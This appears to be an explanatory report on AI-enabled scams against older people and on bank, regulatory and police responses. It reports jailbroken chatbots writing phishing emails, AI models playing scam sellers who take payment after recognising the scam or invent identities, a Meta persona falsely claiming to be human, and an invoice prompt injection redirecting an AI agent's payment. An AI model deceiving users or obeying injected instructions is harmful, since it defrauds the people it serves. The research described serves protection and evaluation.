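An audio watermark is a faint signal hidden in the sound itself, so it might survive where a file label would not. A phone could in principle check for it during a call. But calls pass through software that compresses speech and removes noise, and *CRAW* (2026), which proposes a sturdier watermark, reports that this processing can badly degrade existing ones. Someone could also remove the watermark deliberately. *SoK* (2025) reproduced nine watermarking schemes and found eight new attacks that were highly effective against all of them.

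Police could still ask a company which account produced a recorded clip. That leads to a suspect only if the company knows who the customer is, and the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify asks new users only for an email address.

### Voice models that anyone can download

All these controls work only if the scammer has to go through a company to use the model. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Their company, Zyphra, released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the code to run it. Someone with a copy doesn't need an account, so nobody can ban them, and they can delete any consent check in the code.

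Developers of open models often leave safeguards to the companies that build products with those models. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that people could use its model for fraud and urges anyone who builds a product with it to consider watermarks, consent checks and restrictions on use. Scammers can run the model themselves without adding any of these safeguards.

The effect of stricter commercial services therefore depends on how many criminals switch:

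share of clone scams prevented = share made with checked services × share the check stops × share of stopped scammers who give up

Suppose scammers make 80% of their clones with commercial services, a consent check stops 90% of those, and a quarter of the scammers it stops give up. The check would then prevent 18% of clone scams (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25). If open models became so easy to use that only 5% gave up, the check would prevent less than 4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many blocked scammers switch to another tool.

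Consent checks are still worth requiring, because they place little burden on honest users and some criminals lack the skill to install a model from a code repository instead. But large scam operations can hire someone who has that skill, and a scammer whose voice clone fails can still have an accomplice cry down the phone.

### Will chatbots help to write the scam?

Text generators have the same two kinds of safeguard, refusals and account bans. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test whether six leading models would write phishing messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, while the safeguards of the other four often failed.

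The researchers then sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. With so few volunteers, the true rate for similar people could be between about 6% and 18%.

This is much lower than the 54% who clicked on AI-written emails in research that the Senate Aging Committee cited. In that research, though, the AI had first gathered information about each recipient, whereas these emails came from shared templates. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, which may have made them more careful. They came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, so some were probably more technically literate than most people their age.

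The experiment shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people. Because it had no younger group and no human-written emails for comparison, it does not show that older people are easier to deceive than anyone else, or that AI made the emails more effective. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that only five of the nine emails got any clicks.

One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers that he had nearly lost money in a real scam recently, but his bank had declined the payment.

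Even with better training, a model can't always tell when to refuse to write an email, because a genuine message from a bank and a fake one may be identical. Developers can learn more about a user's purpose by monitoring requests across an account, such as requests for hundreds of bank notices in several languages. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models. They argue that the law should require such monitoring and perhaps make companies liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate.

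### Newer models and the trusting buyer

More recent results suggest that refusals are still unreliable. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten models in November 2026 on a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with another copy of the same model as the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

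Squire gave the simulated buyers four personalities. The "credulous" buyer saw nothing strange in the fee and would pay it once given an account to send it to. The "guarded" buyer refused to send money to a stranger without some sign that they were a real person who could be found. The table shows how often each of them paid, for six of the ten models.

| Model playing the seller | Credulous buyer paid | Guarded buyer paid |
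|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 took money from nearly every credulous buyer, but they almost always agreed to payment on delivery when the guarded buyer objected. Because their apparent good behaviour depended on the buyer's caution, a developer who tested them only with a guarded buyer would have concluded that they were safe. Credulous buyers, who most need protection, would then have been less protected than guarded ones.

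With the guarded buyer, Kimi K3 invented an identity. It made up a phone number in 16 of those conversations and received the money every time. A real victim might do no better, since few people call a number just to check that it exists.

Counting refusals can also understate how well a model protects people. Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in only three conversations, but in 88 it changed the terms so that the buyer paid nothing until the furniture arrived, which kept the buyer's money as safe as a refusal would have. It therefore makes more sense to score a model by what happens to the victim's money than by whether it refuses.

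Recognising a scam is also not enough to stop a model from carrying it out. In 133 conversations, the AI seller identified the exchange as a possible scam, in its messages or its private reasoning, and took the payment anyway. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

The sellers' behavior is more informative than the payment rates. It shows what a model would do to someone who trusts it, and developers can run that test before release. The payment rates do not predict how real people would behave, because the buyers were software instructed to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee.

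### When the older person uses the chatbot

Many older people also use AI themselves. In a 2025 University of Michigan poll, 55% of Americans over 50 had used a chatbot or voice assistant. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the poll, describes a test of whether chatbots give older people safe answers, along with tools to improve those answers.

The researchers built their list of risks from 25 reports of AI harming older people, 1,000 posts from an online forum about elder care, and six earlier studies of older people, carers and clinicians. Three researchers sorted the material independently, then settled their disagreements. They kept a risk only if the same exchange would be materially safer for a typical younger adult. The final list has 50 types of risk, covering mental well-being, money, medicine, manipulation and abuse, and privacy.

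An ordinary safety filter would not flag a question about how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, for example, but the task could be dangerous for someone who is unsteady on a ladder. Other risks include unsuitable financial advice, failure to spot a scam, and technical instructions that leave a device less secure.

The researchers wrote 500 example prompts, used AI to generate thousands more and kept 3,249 risky ones. They tested ten models on 500 of these. An answer counted as safe only if it explicitly acknowledged the age-related danger and avoided helping with the risky action, for instance by suggesting a safer alternative. The table shows the results for seven of the models. The last column shows how many answers were safe after the researchers' own tool analysed each prompt and gave the model safety guidance.

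| Model | Safe | Failed one requirement | Failed both | Safe with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 57.8% | 13.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% | 82.4% |
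| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% | 72.0% |

Seven of the ten models gave unsafe answers more than half the time. But most of those answers failed only one requirement, and the published scores do not show which. For example, a chatbot might tell everyone who asks about a ceiling light to wait for daylight, switch off the power and have somebody hold the ladder. This is good advice for an 80-year-old, but the benchmark would count it as unsafe because it does not mention age. The benchmark therefore scores models higher for mentioning the user's age than for giving everyone careful advice.

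The models seemed better at recognizing unsafe prompts than at answering them safely. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95% of the prompts as unsafe when asked to judge them, but only 45% of its answers to them were safe. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model that flagged every prompt would score 100%. Still, the results with guidance suggest that a reminder at the right moment can change an answer a great deal. These models are now at least a generation old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave.

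The last column may also make the guidance look more effective than it is. The guidance came from the same list of risks that the researchers used to mark the answers, so models were partly receiving hints about the marking scheme.

### Filters and their false alarms

The five general-purpose safety filters that Fan and colleagues tested caught only 6% to 38% of the risky prompts, because the danger lay in the user's circumstances rather than in any forbidden word. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 96% after extra training on the new examples.

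That filter's published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of safe prompts. As with scam calls, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when real dangers are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 questions were risky, the filter would raise about two false alarms for each risky question it caught. That is tolerable if a false alarm only adds a line of advice, but not if it stops someone from getting an answer about their pension.

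Real questions may also be harder to classify, because AI wrote most of the test prompts and their safe counterparts, and the filter may have learned some quirks of AI writing. The researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their sources may miss people who do not use online forums or who rely on a carer to operate the technology, and these are often the people with the least technical literacy.

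### A label that scrolled off the screen

Fan and colleagues cite a death that the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz investigated in 2025. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had lived with cognitive impairment since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious chatbot persona that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He packed a suitcase and set out to visit her. He fell on the way to the train and later died of his injuries.

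Meta had labelled the messages as AI-generated in a line at the top of the chat, but Reuters reported that the persona's first few messages had pushed that line off the screen.

Even if the label had stayed visible, Wongbandue would still have had to understand what "AI" meant, believe the label when the chatbot insisted it was real, and remember it while packing. Repeating the label every few messages might help someone who had forgotten, though people would soon stop noticing it. A better label is not much use to someone who cannot understand it. It may help relatives more, because a daughter who looks at the phone can see at once that her father has been talking to an AI.

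The safeguard is better built into the chatbot's own behaviour. A developer can train a persona not to claim to be human, give out a real address or invite anyone to meet it, and can check its messages for all three before they reach the user. None of this requires the user to understand AI or the company to know about his stroke. Adults who enjoy role-play in which a character claims to be human would lose a little realism. A company could limit that loss by letting the character stay in role until the user starts to make real travel plans.

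It is less clear how a chatbot should tell impaired users that it is not real. The safety policy in *GRANDGUARD*, which draws on dementia-care guidelines, advises against confronting them with reality checks or quizzing their memory. A blunt "I am not real" might distress someone without persuading them. But a chatbot can gently discourage a user from travelling to meet it, and it must at least not tell them where to go.

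### What European law forbids

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules on labelling AI and on exploiting people. Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Such a person is close to the opposite of the user with the least technical literacy. Under the Act's preamble, developers should also consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is meant for them too. The notice must appear by the first interaction, so a single line at the start of a months-long chat may be enough to comply.

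The ban on exploitation in Article 5 has three conditions. The AI system must exploit a vulnerability that results from a person's age, disability, or particular social or economic situation. Its aim or effect must be to materially distort the person's behaviour. The distortion must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. Because the second condition covers effects as well as aims, a regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour.

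Low technical literacy is not on the list. A healthy 50-year-old who does not understand what a chatbot is would have to qualify through their social or economic situation, which looks difficult.

Wongbandue's case happened in the United States, where the Act does not apply. A similar case in Europe might depend on how the word "exploit" is interpreted. His impairment presumably made him easier to persuade, and the harm could hardly have been greater, but the company could reply that its chatbot flirted with everyone the same way.

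The ban probably does little about voice cloning. The European Commission's guidelines give scams aimed at older people as an example of what the ban covers, but criminals who already break fraud laws will ignore it too. A cloning service does not itself exploit the victim's age when a customer misuses it. The ban therefore matters most for legitimate companies whose own products manipulate people.

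The EU AI Act's ban on AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have been liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it, and several countries missed the 2025 deadline for naming theirs. How regulators and courts will interpret "exploit" and "significant harm" is still largely untested.

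### Guess who is vulnerable, or take care with everyone?

A chatbot could look for signs that a user is old or confused and be more careful with that user, while still answering everyone else freely. Fan and colleagues recommend treating age as "one cue among several" and avoiding patronising language, but their comparison of age groups describes older adults in general as coping poorly under pressure and being confused by complex technology. A chatbot that assumed this would talk down to a retired network engineer and fail to take care with a 30-year-old who has never changed a setting.

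Guessing which users are at risk also produces false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are at serious risk, and that a chatbot identifies 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would protect 30 people, miss 20, and give special care to 95 others who don't need it, about three quarters of everyone it flagged.

Keeping the guesses is also dangerous. A record of which users are lonely, forgetful or easily persuaded would be valuable to a scammer who stole it, and tempting to a company that sells advertising or subscriptions.

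Caution towards everyone avoids these errors, but some kinds deprive users of a lot. A chatbot that refused to discuss investments with anybody would protect a few people from bad decisions and deny everyone else useful information. The sensible rule depends on what users would lose. They lose almost nothing when a chatbot refuses to claim to be human, so every user should have that protection by default. Where caution would mean withholding information, the chatbot can ask a question first, or explain the risk and then answer.

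In many cases, a chatbot can decide how to respond from the request alone. Someone who asks how to buy $5,000 of gift cards to get a grandson out of jail is in danger at any age, and the chatbot should suggest calling the grandson first. Someone repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark should wait for daylight, whether they are 80 or 30. Banks do the same when they interrupt an unusual payment without first deciding whether the customer is easily fooled.

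Some dangers depend on facts that a user's request doesn't include, such as another medicine they take that interacts badly with a new one. The chatbot can ask everyone what else they are taking, as a pharmacist would. But someone with dementia may not be able to answer reliably, and a chatbot that can't check their answer should send them to a pharmacist who can see their records.

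## Do banks protect customers better when they must refund scam losses?

A company's decision to build good safeguards depends partly on who loses money without them. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked by criminals into making a bank transfer. If the rule makes banks prevent more scams, it protects even customers who know nothing about technology and have never heard of the rule.

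### Who should bear the loss?

The main argument for refunds is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in 1970. A bank sees millions of payments and can learn what a criminal's account looks like, while a customer may meet a particular scam only once. But the bank has little financial reason to use what it knows if the customer bears the whole loss. A check on a payment saves the bank money only when:

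bank's share of the loss × chance of a scam × chance the check stops it × size of the loss > cost of the check

In this example with invented numbers, bank staff phone customers about suspicious £2,000 payments, 5% of which are scams. Each call costs £30 and has a 50% chance of stopping the payment if it is a scam. On average, a call prevents £50 of losses (0.05 × 0.5 × £2,000), so it is worth making. A bank that bears the whole loss will make the call. A bank that bears half saves only £25, so it won't, and neither will a bank that bears none.

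Splitting the cost between two banks, as Britain does, has that drawback, but it also gives the bank that receives the money a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Closing one criminal's account can prevent dozens of scams.

The counter-argument is that refunds give customers less reason to be careful, because they bear less of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Before the British rule began, the consultancy FINTRAIL warned in *Implications of the new regime* that customers might make riskier payments because they expected a refund, and that some people might make false claims.

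Refunds create moral hazard only when customers know about them and suspect that a payment is risky. A mother who pays because she believes her daughter is in jail is not knowingly taking a risk, but someone who half suspects that a very cheap laptop doesn't exist might be. If refunds make anyone careless, it is most likely online shoppers.

### What the British rule requires

Before October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' APP fraud losses, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics, which evaluated the new rule for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR).

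An eligible victim's own bank must now normally refund them within five business days. It can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money. If the bank deducts the full excess on a £5,000 scam, the victim gets £4,900 back and each firm pays £2,450.

Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, but this cap covers over 99% of eligible claims and 95% of the money in them. The excess affects far more people than the cap does. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures that imply an average loss of about £690 in a purchase scam. A victim with that loss would bear around 15% of it because of the excess, which gives shoppers some reason to stay careful. But someone who loses £80, which may be a poor household's food budget for the week, may get nothing back.

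The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It applies to Faster Payments and to CHAPS, a system for large same-day transfers. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the second account.

Victims must also report the scam within 13 months. Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, found that its investment-fraud clients took up to 18 months on average to report. If these clients are typical, many people will discover the biggest losses too late to claim.

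### Who is careless, and who is vulnerable?

Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* explains that a bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank judges negligence against a "consumer standard of caution", under which customers must pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report where required. The bank must prove that the customer did not meet the standard.

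The first part is hardest for someone whom a scammer has coached to dismiss the warning. A bank might also show more warnings than customers can absorb, because each one helps it argue later that the customer ignored advice. While the PSR was drafting the standard, Which? objected in its *PSR consultation on Authorised push payment scams* that the draft placed "very high expectations on consumers".

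Banks have rejected about 3% of scam refund claims because the customer was not cautious enough, although one firm rejected more than 25% and others rejected none.

The standard of caution and the excess do not apply to vulnerable customers, but the £85,000 cap does. For each claim, the bank must treat the customer as vulnerable if their personal circumstances made them "especially susceptible to harm" and this materially affected their ability to protect themselves from that particular scam. A customer with dementia who believed a fake bank official would probably qualify, but one with a broken leg might not, unless being stuck at home had left them dependent on the caller.

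Old age alone does not settle either question. Low technical literacy can count as a vulnerability, because the British rule uses the Financial Conduct Authority's definition, and the regulator's guidance lists poor digital skills among the possible causes. The British rule is therefore broader than the European ban on exploitative AI, which does not mention such skills. A retired accountant with no impairment who was deceived after an hour on the phone would have a weaker case for being considered vulnerable.

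Firms identified vulnerable customers in anywhere from 2% to 38% of claims. Differences between their customers probably don't explain the whole range, so the same person might be classed as vulnerable at one bank and not at another. A bank can also only consider what it knows, and customers who don't realise that their poor eyesight or confusion about the app matters may never mention it.

The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, which is due to cover guidance on the standard of caution. The regulator plans to publish its decisions in May 2027.

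### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics found that average monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in April to December 2023, before the regulator had published its final policy. The difference is equivalent to £73 million a year. The data came from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier adjusted for a peak in fraud every summer and counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, because the most recent scams would otherwise have looked rarer than they were.

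The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no control group to show what would have happened without it. The £73 million figure could understate the rule's effect, if fraud in Britain would otherwise have grown, or overstate it, if banks would have improved their defences anyway. The American laws on suspicious withdrawals were easier to study because states adopted them at different times.

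The evaluators found that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. Receiving firms had generally paid victims nothing before the rule, so those with the most fraud faced the largest new refund costs.

The rule probably reduced fraud, though nobody can say how much of the £73 million it accounts for. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code told the evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls. Other factors may also have contributed, since firms with poor defences have the easiest improvements to make, and a firm often does better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much fraud per pound as the best, which is too large a gap to be mostly bad luck.

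Figures from UK Finance (2026) seem to show the opposite, with APP losses rising by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. But they also include business losses and payments abroad, and UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluators counted it when the victim paid. Many investment scams in the 2025 total therefore took place before the rule began. Impersonation fraud, in which criminals pose as the bank or the police, fell by 12%.

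This explanation fits the latest figures less well. Business Quarter reports that in the first half of 2026, losses rose by 22% from a year earlier and cases by 25%. Purchase scams made up about 69% of the cases, and people usually notice within weeks that their goods haven't arrived, so most of these scams probably happened after the evaluators' data ended in September 2025. However, the PSR finds that the number of claims has been steady since late 2025. The 21% fall is good evidence about the rule's first year, but it may not have lasted.

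### Why 88% and 65% are both correct

The Payment Systems Regulator reports that banks refunded 88% of the money lost to authorised push payment (APP) scams in the first 18 months of the refund rule, counting only claims that banks accepted as eligible. Frontier Economics estimates that banks refunded 65% of all confirmed losses in domestic APP scams, up from 54% before the rule.

Combining the two rates gives a rough breakdown of each £100 that people lose and report. Banks treat about £26 as ineligible, for example because it went to a cryptocurrency exchange. They refund £65 of the other £74, and the victim loses the remaining £9 to the excess, the cap and similar deductions.

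The regulator's method can overstate how fairly a bank treats customers, because it leaves out claims the bank wrongly refuses, so those refusals don't lower its refund rate. Measured against all confirmed losses, individual firms' refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of that gap reflects differences in record-keeping.

Victims as a whole get back even less than 65% of their losses, because only about half of them ask for a refund. If the others lose similar amounts, banks refund about a third of all losses. Victims who don't know the rule exists, or who find claiming too confusing or embarrassing, are probably less likely to ask. Banks could reduce this problem by opening claims themselves when they spot scams in their own data.

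### Was it worth the cost?

For every £100 that criminals took in 2023, banks refunded about £54 and victims lost £46. With 21% less fraud and a 65% refund rate, criminals would take £79, banks would refund about £51, and victims would lose £28. The evaluators likewise found that the total cost of refunds had not changed, though some firms paid much more than before and others much less.

Banks spent more on preventing fraud and handling claims. The table shows how the evaluators weighed this spending against the fall in fraud. It leaves out refunds, which only move money from banks to victims.

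| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Less fraud | +73 |
| Extra costs to banks and other firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Scams not yet reported, if they fell at the same rate | +18 |
| Growth in scams sent abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

The result leaves out two effects that could change it substantially. The regulator had forecast that delays and other friction would cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year, which could make the second total clearly negative. But the evaluators also estimate that 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional harm from a scam. If avoiding that harm were worth even £1,000 per person, the benefit would be almost £30 million a year, more than the highest forecast cost of friction.

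Prevention seems to have saved the banks more than it cost them. They spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on it, and at a 65% refund rate, £73 million less fraud saves them about £47 million in refunds. This fits the argument for making banks liable, which is that having to refund losses gives them a financial reason to prevent fraud.

### Did customers become careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that they did. Banks rejected few claims for lack of caution, only 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the PSR. They rejected 0.2% as false.

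Both figures measure what banks can prove. Firms told the evaluators that the standard of caution was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so most could not have become less careful because of it. Carelessness could still grow as more people learn about it.

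Banks could test whether customers ignore more fraud warnings when they know about the refund rule. A bank could tell a random half of its customers about the rule, then use its app's records to compare how often each half continued after a warning. The same trial would show whether knowing about the rule makes people more likely to claim a refund, which matters just as much.

### Where the rule doesn't reach

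Losses from scams where victims sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after three fairly stable years. This suggests that criminals moved to payments that banks don't have to refund. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the evaluators' 21% figure includes many of them. Which? (2026) points to a sharp increase in scams between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also doesn't cover because the money never passes through Faster Payments.

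The refund rule doesn't cover cash, so if Sharon Brightwell had lived in Britain, her bank would have owed her nothing. Deborah Del Mastro's transfers to Mexico would not have qualified either. If a bank makes transfers harder but lets customers withdraw large sums without questions, scammers may send more couriers, and the rule gives the bank no financial reason to prevent this. The evaluation has no figures on cash, so it can't show whether this has happened.

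Payments by AI agents may become another gap. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, describes a small business that lets an AI agent pay its bills. A criminal hides instructions in an invoice to use different bank details, and the agent follows them. The bank could argue that this is not an unauthorised payment, because the owner authorised the agent to pay. The payment may also fall outside the rule's definition of an APP scam, which requires that a consumer be deceived, because the criminal deceived only the software. A customer who uses an agent because banking apps are confusing could therefore have less protection than one who pays without an agent.

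### Should phone companies and platforms pay too?

Another company could often have stopped a scam before the bank. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British APP cases began online and 16% by phone or text message, and each route accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute money as well as expertise. It represents the banks that currently pay, but its argument follows from the same principle as the refund rule. A platform that sells an advert for a fake investment could check the advertiser before any customer sees the advert, often more cheaply than a bank could talk a convinced investor out of paying.

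Other countries divide responsibility differently. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 2024, and Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The European Union is close to adopting its own rule. A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

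| | Scams covered | Who pays the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Most domestic bank transfers made under deception | The two payment firms, half each, even if neither did anything wrong |
| Singapore | Phishing in which criminals steal login details through a fake website | The bank if it failed in a listed duty; otherwise the phone company if it did |
| Australia | Scams of most kinds, in industries the government designates | Any bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties |
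| European Union (proposed) | Criminals posing as the customer's bank | The customer's bank, subject to conditions |

Singapore's framework sets specific duties, such as requiring banks to send alerts about outgoing payments and phone companies to filter text messages that contain known malicious links. If both have met their duties, the customer bears the loss. Companies therefore know exactly what to build, but have no financial reason to do more. The framework also excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it would not cover someone who makes a bank transfer after a fake distress call.

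Australia's law is broader and covers online platforms, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. But victims are entitled to compensation only if a company has broken its duties. Someone who saw a fake advert, took a phone call and then made a transfer might have a complaint against three companies, without knowing what any of them should have done. Pursuing those complaints would be hard for a person who struggles to fill in an online form. In Britain, the same person makes one claim to their own bank and doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault.

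The two approaches can be combined. The victim's bank could pay the refund first and then recover part of it from a platform or phone company that failed in its duties. Under the political agreement behind the European rule, a platform would have to repay banks if it knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission is also using existing powers against Meta, which it accuses of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts.

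Phone companies have a stronger defence than advertising platforms, because they can't hear what callers say on private calls and normally shouldn't try to. But they can block numbers that are certain to be fake, and it would be reasonable to make them pay when they fail to. Automatically dividing every loss among four companies would be less reasonable, since each would bear only a quarter of it and have less reason to pay for an expensive check.

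### When blocking a payment is cheaper than refunding it

Liability can also make banks too cautious. FINTRAIL warned that banks might drop customers who seem likely to fall for scams, particularly older and less technical people. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of serious harm of this kind in the first year, but found that banks had added friction mainly for riskier payments and customers, including people who might be vulnerable.

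Making banks refund scam losses can lead them to block too many payments, because a bank bears part of the loss from a scam it lets through while customers bear most of the harm when it stops an honest payment. Suppose a bank blocks 100 suspicious payments of £2,000, of which five are scams, and each mistaken block does £150 of harm to the customer. The blocks prevent £10,000 of scam losses, but the 95 mistaken ones do £14,250 of harm. The bank still has a reason to block all 100, because it saves £5,000 in refunds.

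## Who may overrule an older customer, and on what grounds?

A bank that blocks a payment overrules the customer, whether the payment is honest or going to a scammer. A customer who is being scammed may be just as certain as one who knows what they are doing. Some countries now let relatives or the police stop an adult from paying, in some cases after the adult has heard the evidence of fraud and rejected it.

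### From a phone call to a police order

The table puts three such powers in order of strength.

| | Trusted person as a contact | Trusted person who must approve | Police restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Ireland; some US banks | India (April 2026 proposal) | Singapore, since July 2025 |
| People covered | Customers who name a contact | Everyone aged 70 or over or with a disability; others by choice | Adults of any age |
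| Trigger | The bank suspects fraud or, in Ireland, can't reach the customer | A transfer above ₹50,000 (about $550) | Police believe the person is about to pay a scammer |
| Power | None over the payment | Can stop the payment | Stops transfers, cash withdrawals and credit |
| Way out | Name nobody | Opt out, with a 24-hour wait | Appeal to the Commissioner of Police |

According to the Reserve Bank of India's April paper, a trusted person in Ireland supports the customer but has no authority to make decisions, while one in the United States can get into the account only if the customer has also signed a financial power of attorney, a document that lets someone else handle their money. A bank can therefore call a customer's daughter, and the daughter can call her mother, but the mother can still make the payment. The call may often be enough, as it reportedly was in most of the suspicious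 cases that Alabama's investment professionals handled.

Swedish banks can require someone the customer trusts to approve a particular payment. India proposed to make such approval routine for older and disabled customers. Its Reserve Bank argued that a trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the customer. This is true when the victim is alone with the phone, but Sharon Brightwell's grandson was beside her and panicked as much as she did. If she had been paying by bank transfer and he had been her trusted person, he would probably have approved the payment.

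Customers could have opted out 24 hours after asking to, once the bank had explained the risks. A day's wait would defeat a scammer in a hurry, but a "digital arrest" can last longer. The Reserve Bank also saw a legal difficulty, because the trusted person would decide whether the customer could transfer the money despite having no claim to it.

The draft rules of November 2026 make the scheme voluntary for customers of every age, as Deccan Chronicle reports, and let each customer choose the threshold. According to IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026), the trusted person would see the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer had written. They would have no access to the account and no liability for its transactions. If they don't respond within an hour, perhaps because they are asleep, the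 payment is refused, whether it is a scam or legitimate.

The draft also exempts every payment through UPI, India's main instant-payment system, so a scammer can ask for the money that way. If 5% of customers named a trusted person, half of the scams against those customers used a covered channel, and the trusted person stopped 80% of those, the scheme would stop 2% of scams (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but take-up and the exemption would matter far more than how alert the trusted person is.

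### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act is for people "who refuse to believe that they are being scammed", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Introduction of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2024). According to the ministry's *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer may issue a restriction order only if the officer reasonably believes that the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow to pay one, and that the order is necessary to protect the person. Other attempts to convince the person must have failed first.

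Relatives can give the police evidence. Officers also consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

By default, the police send the order to Singapore's seven major retail banks. It blocks all credit, cash machine withdrawals and transfers, including transfers made at a bank counter. The customer must apply to the police for money to buy food or pay bills. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months. The customer or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Commissioner's decision is final, so the head of the police judges whether his own officers were right. An appeal to a court or tribunal would be a stronger safeguard for customers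 whose payments are legitimate, such as someone sending money to a real fiancé abroad.

The police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it. The minister did not say whether the two people whose orders ran out had changed their minds, or whether anyone had paid a scammer by another route. Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, so the police have evidently treated the power as a last resort.

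The minister of state Sun Xueling told parliament that the orders would at first apply only to banks, although scammers might turn to cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance firms and e-wallets (Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*). An order also can't recover cash that someone has already withdrawn.

A member of parliament asked whether banks could offer gentler restrictions, such as a limit on each transaction. The banks replied that this would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority. As a result, a person who is wrong about only one "investment adviser" must still ask the police for access to money for groceries.

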